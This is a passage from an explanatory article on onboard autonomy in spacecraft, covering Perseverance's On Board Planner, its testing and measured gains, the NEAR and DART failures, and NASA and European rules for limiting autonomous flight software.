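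Caution also led operators to cut observations before the sol began. Slides from JPL quote a report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the plan could not meet its limits on battery charge. Operators had to cancel the disposal of a rock sample from one instrument and shorten the weather measurements. If the battery then held more charge than predicted, as it often did, these cuts had been unnecessary.

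Perseverance could afford less of this waste because its mission required more work per sol than Curiosity's (JPL, 2024). By March 2021, a scheduler on the ground was automatically arranging the rover's sleep and heating, and a tool explained the scheduler's choices to operators (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). This saved people work, but the schedules still depended on predictions.

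### What operators send

For the On Board Planner, operators send a plan file instead of a master sequence. The plan file can hold up to 100 activities, each with commands that people have prepared. Operators specify how long each activity should take, when it may run, how important it is and when the rover must cut it off. They also list the parts that need heating and any equipment that two activities cannot share. For the plan as a whole, they set limits on power and battery charge, including the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over.

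An activity can also depend on the outcome of another. Photographs taken after a drive might require only that the drive has finished, since people want to see where the rover stopped even if the drive failed. A second drive might require that the first one succeeded. Operators can also let an activity go ahead if the one before it has finished or was never scheduled, so that dropping one activity doesn't cancel everything after it.

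The planner can schedule only the activities people have requested and the actions that support them, such as waking the rover or heating a motor. It can leave out a requested activity that does not fit, but it cannot add an unrequested measurement when the rover passes an interesting rock. Remote Agent's planner had more freedom because it started from a goal and worked out which turns and engine states the spacecraft needed.

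At first, JPL limited this authority further. The first release kept the activities in their original order and closed the gaps between them (Waldram, 2025, *Rollout of the Simple Planner*). The second could change the order and add optional activities, which operators had prepared in case time and energy were left over. Simple Planner is JPL's name for the whole system, including the tools operators use on Earth.

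### Placing activities one by one

The scheduler takes activities in order of priority. It tries to place each one at a time that satisfies the constraints, including the time and energy the rover needs for heating and staying awake. Unlike a backtracking search, it never changes an earlier placement.

This way of scheduling can leave out an activity that would have fit. Suppose an important panorama takes an hour and can run at any time between 12:00 and 16:00, while a less important measurement has to run from 12:00 to 13:00. If the scheduler puts the panorama at 12:00, there is no room for the measurement, even though both would fit if the panorama started at 13:00. Operators can prevent this by giving the measurement a higher priority or by starting the panorama's allowed range at 13:00, but they have to notice the problem first.

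JPL accepted this weakness to save computing time. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) lists limited computation among the main difficulties. The scheduler shares a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the flight software, some of it critical to the rover's safety. With ten activities and five possible times for each, placing the activities one by one takes at most 50 checks, while trying every combination would take nearly 10 million.

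It also let engineers calculate a limit on the scheduler's running time before they built it. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula for this in terms of the number of activities, *n*, and the number of heating periods, *p*. Its fastest-growing term simplifies to:

(8 + 128(1 + *p*)³) × *n*³

Doubling the number of activities from 10 to 20 therefore multiplies this term by eight, even if the number of heating periods stays the same. A full search would grow far faster. The engineers also proved that the scheduler would always finish. To make this possible, they replaced a calculation that found heating times by repeated approximation with a table that always took the same time to consult.

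The scheduler considers only some of the 100 activities at once. When the rover completes one, another can take its place. JPL had planned to add this feature in the second release, but moved it to the first after tests showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected.

### Starting again during the sol

The rover makes a new schedule in any of these situations:

- A new plan takes effect.
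- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the rover stops it or prevents it from starting.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

A second program, the plan controller, acts as the executive and handles smaller changes. If the rover is idle and the next activity's conditions are met, the controller starts it early. If a motor is still too cold, the controller extends the heating and delays the activity. JPL (2022) calls these adjustments pulling and pushing activities. If the delay is too long, the controller drops the current start time and the scheduler looks for another.

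Scheduling takes time, so by the time a new schedule is ready, the start times of some activities in it could already have passed. To prevent this, the scheduler leaves unchanged a short period immediately ahead, called the commit window, and the controller continues with the activities already in it. Engineers developed a way to predict each run's duration and adjust the window to match, but they decided that the time saved did not justify the extra software and testing. The rover therefore uses a fixed-length window.

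### A drive ends 40 minutes early

This example, with made-up numbers, shows how these parts work together. Operators have requested a two-hour drive, photographs of the new location and a laser measurement of a rock that AEGIS will choose there. The laser instrument has to warm up before the measurement. The rover must be awake at 16:00 to send data to an orbiter.

| Activity | Original schedule | After the drive ends early |
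|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00 to 13:00 | 11:00 to 12:20 |
| Heat the laser instrument | 12:50 to 13:20 | 12:20 to 12:55 |
| Photograph the new location | 13:00 to 13:20 | 12:20 to 12:40 |
| Measure a rock | 13:20 to 14:20 | 12:55 to 13:55 |
| Sleep | 14:20 to 16:00 | 13:55 to 16:00 |
| Send data to the orbiter | 16:00 | 16:00 |

The early finish triggers a new schedule, whereas a master sequence would have kept the original times and left the rover idle for 40 minutes. The photographs can start immediately because they depend only on the drive being over. The measurement has to wait for the instrument to warm up, because nobody knew the drive would end early. Heating also takes five minutes longer than planned because the air is slightly colder at that time. The measurement therefore starts 25 minutes early instead of 40, and the rover gains 25 minutes of sleep.

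Suppose that driving uses 150 watts more than standing still with the computer on, staying awake uses 100 watts more than sleeping, and the heater uses 60 watts. Driving for 40 fewer minutes saves 100 watt-hours. The additional sleep saves about 42 and the extra heating uses 5, so the battery ends the sol with about 137 watt-hours more than predicted.

Under the first release, the rover could only carry this energy over to later sols. Under the second release, operators might have included an optional half-hour of photography that needed 90 watt-hours, including the energy to stay awake. The planner could have scheduled it at 13:55 and let the rover sleep from 14:25. The rover would still have saved 47 watt-hours.

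If the drive had run late instead, the controller would have delayed the photographs and the measurement. The contact at 16:00 cannot move, because its time depends on when the orbiter passes over. If the measurement no longer fitted before the contact, it would need another time within its permitted range, or the planner would have to leave it out.

### How operators keep control

Operators cannot know the exact schedule in advance, but they can rule out schedules they do not want. They can set a narrow time range to limit how far an activity can move, and use dependencies to keep activities in order. Each restriction also makes the planner less able to use time that becomes free.

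Chien's example of an activity that needs protection is a drive that must start by a certain time but can't begin until a camera has finished. If the photography runs long, the controller will delay the drive, perhaps past its latest start. Operators used to leave a gap between the two activities. Now they can set a cutoff for the photography, and the rover will stop it in time for the drive to start.

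Activities that need heating can still require some of the old caution in scheduling. If a heated activity can move by less than 15 minutes, the ground planning tool adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier. The equipment is then more likely to be warm in time, but the rover has to wake up earlier and run its heaters longer, which uses some of the energy that the planner is supposed to save.

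Operators also need to know the order in which the scheduler will place activities, because it does not revise its choices and on some sols the order determines whether everything fits. They therefore now check how a range of possible sols might turn out instead of calculating exact times.

### From prototype to Mars

Development of Perseverance's onboard scheduler began in 2016, four years before the rover left Earth. Rabideau and Benowitz described an early version in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (2017). As the rover approached Mars, it was still uncertain whether the scheduler would be used. *Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* said that the scheduler, "if deployed", would be an unprecedented use of autonomy in a key role on a major mission.

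The rover landed with the old way of commanding it, which gave the team time to learn how it behaved before they changed anything. They then introduced the planner in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The verification campaign begins |
| Spring 2022 | Engineers carry out most software tests for the first release |
| July and November 2022 | The team runs complete tests on a nearly identical rover on Earth |
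| February to May 2023 | Scientists and operators walk through plans every week |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controls Perseverance in three short trials |
| August 2023 | Operators hold a final rehearsal with the rover on Earth |
| 5 October 2023 | Operational use begins |

More than 150 staff completed the training before October 2023. It consisted of seven sessions with over ten hours of material.

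The trials on Mars, which Chien calls "toe-dips", demonstrated basic capabilities before the team relied on the planner for harder work.

### Testing a schedule that changes

Like Remote Agent's team, the engineers faced far more possible schedules than they could test. They divided the planner's tests into 32 groups covering 154 requirements, then checked individual capabilities in Mars-like conditions.

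In one test of dependencies, activity C needed activity A to succeed and activity B to finish. D could run if C had finished or was never scheduled, and E depended on D in the same way. An engineer deliberately made A fail. The planner removed C, as it should have, but kept D and E. Rover drivers planned to arrange their own activities this way.

The engineers also tested for operator mistakes. If a condition in a plan names an activity that doesn't exist in the current plan or the previous two, the software treats the condition as unmet, even if the condition was that the activity had not run. A mistyped activity number can therefore block an observation but cannot let one start by accident.

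Engineers did most of this testing on a software simulator that ran six times faster than real time, so a sol took about four hours. They used a testbed with two real rover computers for some tests of heating and computing speed. They also converted plans from actual operations between sols 100 and 600 into the new form. These included plans from the 2022 drive to the delta, which they reran in simulation to compare how far the rover would have driven under each method.

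Real plans are better test material than scenarios invented before launch, like those used for Remote Agent. But operators had written the real plans cautiously, for fixed times, so the plans gave no evidence of what people would ask for once they trusted the planner. Chien also notes that JPL relied less on testing whole scenarios than it had with CASPER on Earth Observing-1. Testing capabilities separately makes failures easier to explain but can miss those that occur only when several conditions combine.

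### Fifty-seven anomalies

The campaign for the first release found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several critical ones involved heating. Before the rover uses a motor, the planner has to read the motor's temperature, look up the target temperature and how long heating should take, and start heating early enough. It treats temperature as constant within each ten-minute interval to keep the calculation short. Two activities that use the same motor can share a heating period, unless one of them moves. Heating may also begin while the main computer is asleep.

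Heating a motor too early wastes energy, and using it while it is still too cold could damage it. Driving software can respond to an unexpected obstacle by stopping, but the rover must always manage its temperature and battery. The planner's connections with the systems that control heat and power were therefore among the riskiest parts of the project.

Engineers fixed some of the 57 anomalies by changing the software, then repeated the tests that had exposed them. For others, they wrote flight rules telling operators what to avoid, as Remote Agent's team had done. Perseverance's operators may have to follow such rules for years, but changing the software required more testing. When a new version of the flight software arrived during the campaign, engineers repeated a large part of their earlier tests, much of it by hand.

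These problems were found on Earth. Chien reports very few anomalies in almost two years of operations on Mars, and none that made the team go back to master sequences.

### Two years in control

The team chose to return to a master sequence once, while Mars was on the far side of the Sun from 8 November to 1 December 2023. That position disrupts radio contact, so operators were least able to respond to a problem during those weeks. The rover was also parked, so keeping the planner in control would probably have had little benefit.

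Parjan and Gaines report some benefits from the first weeks. The drive to the parking place covered 70 metres more than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. The planner saved energy on every sol, but about 20 percent of the savings was wasted because the battery had reached its charge limit. Operators could not yet send optional activities to use that energy on the same sol.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had run 11,864 activities, or about 18 per sol, and produced 10,688 schedules. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), an abstract for a later talk with the same title, reports that by December 2025 the totals had passed 700 sols, 12,000 activities and 20 km of driving.

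The abstract also reports that the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Some of these revisions are routine rather than responses to surprises, because the rover makes a new schedule whenever it wakes and about once an hour while it is awake. The totals are good evidence of reliability but poor evidence of productivity, since Perseverance would have driven and taken pictures with master sequences too.

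One of those plans covered sols 1214 to 1216, when the rover drilled a sample from a rock named Cheyava Falls. NASA announced in 2025 that the sample contained potential signs of ancient microbial life. Chien lists this among the discoveries made under the planner's control. The discovery shows that the mission used the planner for some of its most important work, but not that the planner improved the science, because a master sequence could have commanded the same drilling.

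The planner may improve some measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for minerals and organic material, works best within a certain temperature range. Operators who scheduled heating at fixed times had to heat it for longer than it would probably need, so it was often too warm. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or start the measurement as soon as SHERLOC is ready. Parjan and Gaines also list better science from more precise heating among the early results, but neither they nor Chien give measurements of the improvement.

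### Forecasts and measured gains

A few months before the rollout, Verma, Maimone and colleagues forecast in their 2023 paper on Perseverance's autonomy that the planner could reduce energy use by up to 20 percent, and that campaigns of driving and arm measurements could take 25 percent fewer sols. The shorter campaigns would mean doing a third more work per sol.

The first numerical estimate of extra activities was much lower. In an analysis he calls informal, Chien estimates that optional activities added about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities from sol 1319, in early November 2024, to the autumn of 2025. The estimate includes every optional activity as a gain from the planner, though operators might have found room for some of them in a master sequence. In the same period, 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, which suggests that operators were offering mostly activities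 they expected to fit. If so, a longer list might have produced more science, even with a lower success rate.

Chien considers the planner more valuable for helping the rover avoid sols spent mainly recharging, a benefit that a count of optional activities also leaves out. The rover may need such a sol when its battery is low. If saved energy lets it avoid one, the rest of the campaign, including the next drive or sample, happens a day sooner. Chien's slides do not include the number of sols the planner has saved this way, so they are not enough to confirm the forecast of 25 percent.

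In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported that, according to a paper, the rover's science productivity had risen by more than 10 percent. The next day, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

A gain of 10 percent per sol would let the rover finish the same work in about 9 percent fewer sols. This is well short of the forecast 25 percent, but the forecast applied only to certain campaigns and described what was possible. The 10 percent gain is closer to the 7.7 percent from optional activities, and a fuller measure could reasonably be higher because it could include the sols saved.

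The figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, and each possible baseline has a weakness. The simplest is Perseverance's own record before October 2023. But the rover later climbed steep, slippery ground on the crater rim and went two months without autonomous driving, and the mission lost experienced staff, all of which would make the planner's benefit look smaller than it was. The operators had also gained experience and other software had improved, which would make the benefit look larger.

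Another method is to compare each sol with the schedule operators would have written for a master sequence. This requires an assumption about how cautious they would have been. If the comparison assumes the margins of 2021, it credits the planner with time that operators might have learned to recover themselves. The result also depends on how science is measured, since a count of activities gives a photograph of the sky the same weight as a rock sample that took weeks of preparation.

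A fairer test would have operators write both kinds of plan for the same sols before knowing how those sols turned out. Engineers could then run the master sequences in simulation, using the durations and temperatures that the rover recorded. Writing both plans would roughly double the planning work on the chosen sols, for a team that is already short of people.

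## Why missions grant autonomy so slowly

Remote Agent planned a spacecraft's activities for a few days in May 1999, but Perseverance's On Board Planner did not begin routine scheduling until 24 years later. The lack of a working planner cannot fully explain this delay. CASPER was planning daily operations on the Earth Observing-1 satellite by early 2005. In 2007, engineers proposed an onboard scheduler based on CASPER for a Mars rover, but they did not get approval.

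### What holds a project manager back

An error can do far more harm on a rover than on an old satellite like Earth Observing-1, which had already met its goals and whose operators could usually step in within hours. Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, and between 1999 and 2023 NASA landed rovers there only in 2004, 2012 and 2021. A rover manager therefore has good reason to let another mission try new software first. The New Millennium Program existed to provide such missions, but Remote Agent carried out plans for only 20 hours, too short a time to show much about how a planner would behave over years.

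Slow processors restricted how spacecraft could plan more than they prevented planning. To work within this limit, CASPER kept most of the week's plan as an outline, and Perseverance's scheduler never moved an activity it had already placed.

Testing is a harder problem to solve, because more money allows more tests but no mission can test every case. Remote Agent's team could test only a tiny fraction of the possible start times for a new plan, and thousands of runs on Earth had not revealed the deadlock that stopped the executive in flight.

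NASA (2024) also holds programme and project managers accountable for the risks they accept. A lost spacecraft leads to a formal investigation, but a rover left idle for an afternoon does not, so a manager takes a personal risk by approving new software that they could avoid by leaving it out. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the cautious decision is often also the sound one. The Deep Space 1 project, for example, had good technical reasons for refusing Remote Agent's patch.

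Finally, a new way of commanding a spacecraft has to replace one that people already know. Perseverance's team needed months of training and practice before its planner took over. Even a change of tools on the ground can introduce errors. Before the NEAR mission's most important engine burn, the operations team switched to a new program for writing command scripts and copied some of the old scripts across by hand, and the script it used was missing a command.

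### NEAR's aborted burn

NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) had been travelling for nearly three years when it began its approach to the asteroid Eros on 20 December 1998. A 15-minute burn was supposed to increase its speed by 650 metres per second. The main engine shut down within a fraction of a second, and contact ended 37 seconds later and did not resume for 27 hours. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reconstructs what happened from scraps of data in the processors' memories.

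The engine jolted the spacecraft sideways as it started, which was normal. The jolt probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared, and the software aborted any burn in which the sideways acceleration passed 0.10. NEAR's only previous use of the engine, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but nobody had recognised its significance.

The abort should have been harmless, because the spacecraft had a script for ending a burn early and a safe mode to wait in. But the script was missing the command to return control of the spacecraft's attitude from its thrusters to its reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft without using fuel. The 1997 version had included that command, and the investigators could not find out when or why the script had changed.

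| Time after the abort | What the spacecraft did |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Began turning to its safe attitude with the thrusters, which set it rotating at about 1 degree per second |
| 24 seconds | Cut power to the thrusters; the wheels took over but could not stop the turn, and the solar panels swung past the Sun |
| 5 minutes | Dropped to a lower safe mode because the panels still did not face the Sun |
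| 38 minutes | Fired the thrusters to remove the excess rotation |
| 43 minutes | Fired them again, because the missing command had let the thrusters add new rotation |
| 48 minutes | Switched to a backup attitude computer when the second firing took too long |
| 59 minutes | Detected low voltage and switched off equipment, including the data recorder, which lost its contents |
| 8.5 hours | Began the last of 15 such firings, then settled facing the Sun |

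The switch to the backup computer restored the normal settings, including control by the wheels. In simulations this quickly ended the trouble, but in flight the firings continued. A rule that limited each firing to five minutes kept switching between the two attitude computers. After five switches, another rule stopped the switching to prevent an endless loop, which also removed the limit on the firings. Some later firings were very long, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds.

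The spacecraft lost 29 kg of fuel, but it was stable and its battery was full when contact resumed. It photographed Eros while flying past on 23 December, and a new burn on 3 January put it on course to return in February 2000, 13 months late. It had enough fuel left for the original mission, but little or no margin.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that fault protection had kept the battery from draining completely before the spacecraft faced the Sun again, but had not prevented the long recovery and had possibly made it worse. Operators could not have done better from Earth. A signal took almost 21 minutes each way, so even with unbroken contact, their first command in response to the abort would have arrived after the first of the 15 firings had begun.

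The investigators never fully explained the event. They ran more than 128 simulations with copies of all six flight processors and the flight code, and could reproduce roughly the first 47 minutes. The simulations that came closest to the later behaviour assumed that the gyroscopes were 7 to 10 times noisier than measurements showed. A review of the code and its settings found 17 errors, some of which could have prolonged the recovery, but the errors did not account for all of it. The investigators found no evidence of a hardware failure.

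NEAR had no planner, and its software made no choices about the mission. People had set the threshold too low, left a command out of the script and missed both mistakes in review. The investigators found that the software then performed every action its designers had intended, but they still called its failure to prevent the fuel loss a "clear design flaw". They also found the safe modes too complex, with control passing repeatedly between computers. Autonomy was therefore a cause in the sense that several simple responses, each reasonable, combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

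NEAR's engineers had also taken precautions against a repeat of the Clementine failure. In May 1994 a software error held that spacecraft's thrusters open for 11 minutes and used up the fuel it needed to fly past an asteroid. Clementine's protective timers were also software, and they contained a bug. NEAR therefore had electronic circuits that closed each thruster after 20 or 40 milliseconds unless the software repeated the command. The circuits worked as designed, but they could not help when the software kept repeating the command.

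### DART's collision in 2005

In NASA's 24-hour DART test in 2005, a spacecraft in Earth orbit was meant to find an old military satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without human help. The later asteroid impact mission of the same name was unrelated. NASA withheld the full mishap report because of export controls, so the public account is its *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

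DART launched on 15 April and arrived near the MUBLCOM satellite as planned. It then began using far more propellant than expected. Less than 11 hours into the flight, it hit MUBLCOM. Almost four minutes later, it began to leave because it calculated that its propellant was nearly gone, although about 30 percent was left. MUBLCOM survived and resumed operating after its computer restarted. DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range flight.

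The trouble began with DART's estimate of its own position and speed. Its software repeatedly predicted both, measured them with its sensors, and combined the results. In simplified form:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the prediction is 100 metres and the measurement is 110, a gain of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 105 metres, while a gain of 0.1 gives 101. DART's engineers had lowered the gain late in development, so the software gave too much weight to its own predictions.

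When prediction and measurement differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again with data from a satellite navigation receiver. The receiver's speed measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The software had to start again about every three minutes, and in that time an uncorrected error of that size adds up to 108 metres. Each time, the thrusters fired to correct course errors that were partly imaginary.

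The team knew about the fault in the receiver but had never installed the fix. Most members thought the software did not use the receiver's speed measurements, because the change that added them to the calculation was poorly documented. The simulated receiver used in testing measured speed perfectly, so the tests could not reveal the problem. The specification required the software to tolerate speed errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it could not handle an error a third that size.

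A laser-based sensor should have taken over near MUBLCOM and measured the distance to it directly. That measurement would switch on only if DART passed within 6.3 metres of a point 200 metres behind the satellite, and DART missed that zone by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept supplying accurate directions but no distances, so DART steered straight at the satellite without knowing how far away it was.

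The collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that "there was not one single cause" (*A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*, 2006). NASA's overview lists a dozen root causes, including inexperience, schedule pressure and a team that rejected expert advice. The lowered gain shows how they combined. Engineers had changed it after correcting an error in a simulation, too close to launch to test the change properly.

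Like NEAR, DART made very few decisions itself. It mainly followed a timed sequence of fixed commands, an approach its builder had carried over from a rocket. It was autonomous chiefly in that nobody could command it. Its designers had left out a command link because they considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. During the rendezvous, operators noticed the navigation problem and then the excessive propellant use, but could only watch. With a command link, they could not have corrected the navigation, but they might have called off the approach. Unlike NEAR's team, they were close enough for such a command to arrive in time, so their inability to intervene came from a choice about autonomy rather than from distance.

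### NASA's risk and software classes

NASA's current directive on how much risk a mission may take, in force since November 2024, divides robotic missions into four classes. The head of the relevant mission directorate chooses a mission's class by weighing its priority, length, complexity and cost. Complexity includes whether anyone could service the spacecraft. The entries below are guidelines, so a short mission can still be in Class A.

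| Mission class | Priority | Main mission | Flight software | Independent review of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | More than 5 years | Class B | For projects in NASA's Categories 1 and 2 |
| B | High | 3 to 5 years | Class B | For projects in NASA's Categories 1 and 2 |
| C | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Class B | If the directorate selects the project |
| D | Low | Less than 1 year | Class C | If the directorate selects the project |

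NASA (2022) classifies software on a different scale that uses the same letters, defined in a directive valid until March 2027. Class A is for software that astronauts depend on, so even the most important robotic mission normally has Class B flight software. Class B covers the software a spacecraft needs to operate or meet its main objectives. Class C includes software for a secondary instrument and all software on Class D missions. Classes D, E and F cover research tools, early prototypes and office systems.

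A cheap prototype planner can begin in Class E. Once a programme agrees to fly it, even as a test, its developers should bring it up to the class required for its use in flight. For mission-critical software, this includes ensuring that the planner can put the spacecraft into a safe state, rejects hazardous commands that arrive out of order, and cannot create a known hazard through a single action. An operator must take at least two independent steps to override the planner.

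If software is safety-critical, NASA also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the rule "heat the motor if it is cold and the battery is charged". Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two in which only one is. This is a demanding standard for ordinary code, but it says less about a planner. Every line of a planner can pass while its model omits a flight rule, and the test would not expose a deadlock that depends on exact timing. (Both directives apply to JPL, which a university runs for NASA, only as far as its contract specifies.)

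A mission's class can also become out of date. According to eoPortal's *DART*, the 2005 mission began as a proposal for a low-cost Class D experiment. By launch, its cost had grown from $47 million to $110 million, and it had become the first flight demonstration for NASA's new plans to explore the Moon and Mars. NASA was now less willing to accept a failure, but the spacecraft's design still could not tolerate a single fault. The investigators recommended that managers review a mission's class whenever its importance changes.

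How much the class itself affects behaviour is debatable. NASA slides from 2023 describe the differences between classes as "more psychological" and cultural than quantitative. By this account, a Class A team accepts delays and overspending to push technical risk towards zero, while a Class D team has little room for either. New planning software adds both technical risk and the risk of delays and overspending, so it does not fit comfortably in any class. It needs a team that has the time and money for long tests and can tolerate a failure. Earth Observing-1's extended mission came close to meeting both conditions.

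### The European scale

European missions use standards from ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. In October 2025 a revised standard replaced ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008). ECSS (2025) defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission:

| Level | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follows real-time control from Earth, with a few stored commands for safety |
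| E2 | Carries out operations that people planned in advance |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events, using procedures stored on board |
| E4 | Replans its mission to meet goals |

An ordinary command sequence is at E2. Remote Agent and CASPER would be at E4. Perseverance's planner falls between E3 and E4 because it makes new schedules throughout the sol, but only from activities that people have requested. Rover AutoNav is harder to place because the scale describes how a spacecraft runs its whole mission, while AutoNav does one job within it. The six levels that Remote Agent's developers proposed were instead meant to let one mission move the same software gradually from individual commands to goals.

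The rules that come with the scale probably matter more than its levels. Operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately, and a function they have switched off during normal operations must stay off until they switch it on again. They must also be able to see any value an autonomous function uses. The spacecraft must avoid or recover from conflicts between its own actions and commands from Earth. CASPER had such a conflict in 2005, when it deleted a planned contact because operators had switched on the transmitter themselves.

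ECSS also sets a minimum for autonomy by requiring each mission to specify how long its spacecraft can continue normal work without contact. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the longest period when the Sun blocks communication. A command sequence can meet this requirement, so the rule ensures that a spacecraft survives without Earth but does not require it to use the time well.

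### How missions limited their software

Long before the 2025 standard, most of the missions had worked out similar limits for themselves.

| System | Scope | Separate checks | How people could stop it | Staged introduction | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Engine, camera, pointing and some switches for a few days | Ordinary fault protection | A single command | Planned, but the team had to skip the first stage | Standby, then the ordinary flight software |
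| Deep Space 1 AutoNav, 1999 | Navigation and burns, in sessions people commanded | Radio navigation from Earth | Cancelling or replacing a burn | Cruise before the asteroid encounter | Burns designed on Earth |
| Earth Observing-1's planning software, from 2003 | Images and transmissions | The executive's rules and the original flight software | Commands at five or more contacts a day | Steps over 14 months | Manual commands or a safe state |
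| DART, 2005 | The whole 24-hour mission | Collision avoidance, with the same navigation data | None | None | A programmed departure |
| Rover AutoNav on Perseverance, from 2021 | Paths between waypoints, outside keep-out zones | Limits on tilt and slip | Sending a path from Earth instead | Short drives on earlier rovers | Stopping until the next commands |
| AEGIS on Perseverance, from 2022 | Aiming at rocks within permitted zones | Flight software repeats the safety checks | Leaving it out of the plan | Pictures before laser measurements | Cancelling the observation |
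| On Board Planner, from 2023 | Times and order of requested activities | A controller checks conditions before each activity | Returning to a master sequence | Three trials, then two releases | A master sequence |

DART was unusual because nobody could stop it, but its collision avoidance had a more common weakness. A check that relies on the same information as the system it checks can miss the same errors. On Earth Observing-1, for example, the executive took many of its rules from the model used by the planner, CASPER. Perseverance's controller can confirm that a motor is warm, but not that operators chose a sensible activity. Deep Space 1's team had a much stronger check on AutoNav because they could compare its results with radio navigation, which did not use AutoNav's pictures.

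The autonomous systems that missions came to use most have fallbacks that lose little, such as ending a drive early or skipping an observation. Flybys and arrivals in orbit rarely have such a fallback, and missions have handled these events with guidance software and carefully prepared command sequences.

### Lost science against lost spacecraft

Advocates of autonomy point to what caution wastes on ordinary days, such as the spare time and energy that Curiosity's master sequences could not use. Perseverance's science productivity has reportedly risen by more than 10 percent with its planner. If Curiosity could have gained as much between its landing in August 2012 and October 2023, it lost about a year's work by going without one. That is a rough guess, since the two rovers have different jobs. A loss of that size would have been very hard to notice, because it would have been spread over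 thousands of sols, none of which looked like a failure.

Operators can point to spacecraft that software has damaged or destroyed. Clementine missed its planned asteroid flyby, NEAR lost 13 months and most of its fuel margin, and DART failed to meet its main objectives. Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engines too early, and the software on ispace's first lander rejected a correct altitude reading. These losses are easier to establish than the gains from a planner, which depend on estimates of what people would have done without one.

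None of those failures came from software that chose a mission's activities. They involved a threshold, a timer, a filter or a script with a missing line, and a spacecraft needs such components even when people write every command. The examples show that flight software is dangerous, but not that planners are safe or that they are more dangerous than other flight software. Far fewer spacecraft have used planners, always under tight limits, and CASPER twice deleted images because of its own repairs.

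A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a rover would do ten years of work without a planner and 10 percent more with one. If the planner caused the loss of the rover at some random time in that decade, the mission would on average get half of the larger total, or 5.5 years of work. With a probability *p* of such a loss, the expected amount of work with the planner is:

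11 × (1 − *p*) + 5.5 × *p*

This equals the original ten years when *p* is about 0.18. On these assumptions, the planner is worth using if it adds less than about an 18 percent chance of losing the rover over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

Few engineers would fly software they thought was that dangerous, so the calculation favours the advocates. But it assigns every year of science the same value, while a mission such as Perseverance has irreplaceable samples to protect. It also leaves out the cost of building and testing the planner. A manager deciding in 2007 had no good way to show that the added risk was below 2 percent a year. Even two years of flight without a loss, as on Perseverance, cannot establish a figure that low, so engineers have to argue for it from the design and its limits.

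Manual operation has risks too, though people tend to treat it as the safe choice. NEAR's operators wrote and reviewed the script that lacked a command. Two months later, one of the spacecraft's computers restarted, and NEAR dropped into its lowest safe mode because the operators had not updated the stored orbit. It entered that mode again in August 1999 after they failed to activate a new orbit. A fair comparison would weigh a planner's errors against mistakes like these rather than against perfect operation.

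### Learned models

The same dispute is harder to settle for software that learns from examples. In work published in 2025 and 2026, developers mostly gave learned models jobs in which an error would do little harm or something else checks the result. The neural network on CogniSAT-6 only detected clouds, the programs in *VAD4Space* only picked out unusual features in images, and engineers reviewed the drives that Claude planned for Perseverance.

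JPL hopes eventually to run systems like Claude on the rovers, but the formal rules offer little guidance on when that would be acceptable. The European levels classify autonomy by what a spacecraft does, so a neural network and a hand-written planner that do the same job get the same level. A neural network would easily satisfy NASA's testing rule for safety-critical code, but the result would not be very informative, because the network runs much the same instructions on every picture and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

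Hoffman and colleagues warned in 1999 that a wrong parameter could be "every bit as deadly" as a wrong line of code. They wanted engineers to review, test and track parameter changes as carefully as code changes. On NEAR, a person could judge whether 0.10 was a sensible limit for acceleration, but nobody can judge one of a neural network's millions of weights that way. Engineers can measure how often a network errs on test pictures, but, as with DART's simulated receiver, the results are only as good as the match between the test and the flight.

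A separate check on the output is a stronger safeguard where one exists. For example, under the learned path ranking proposed for Perseverance, a path would still have to pass the existing clearance check. This works when a safe result is much easier to recognise than to find. It would help less with a learned planner for a whole sol, because a program can check that a schedule leaves enough battery charge but has no simple test for whether the planner dropped the wrong observation.

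### Lessons for other costly failures

The two boards wrote their recommendations for other spacecraft programmes, but many would apply wherever a failure is expensive and hard to reverse. NEAR's investigators wanted teams to simulate the ways an operation could fail as well as the way it should succeed. When they finally simulated an aborted burn, every run showed the effect of the missing command. The team had a simulator that would have revealed the problem, but it was hard to use and often gave strange results, which people had learned to ignore. The board therefore asked for simulators that were easy to use as well as accurate, and suggested giving one person the job of trying to break the software.

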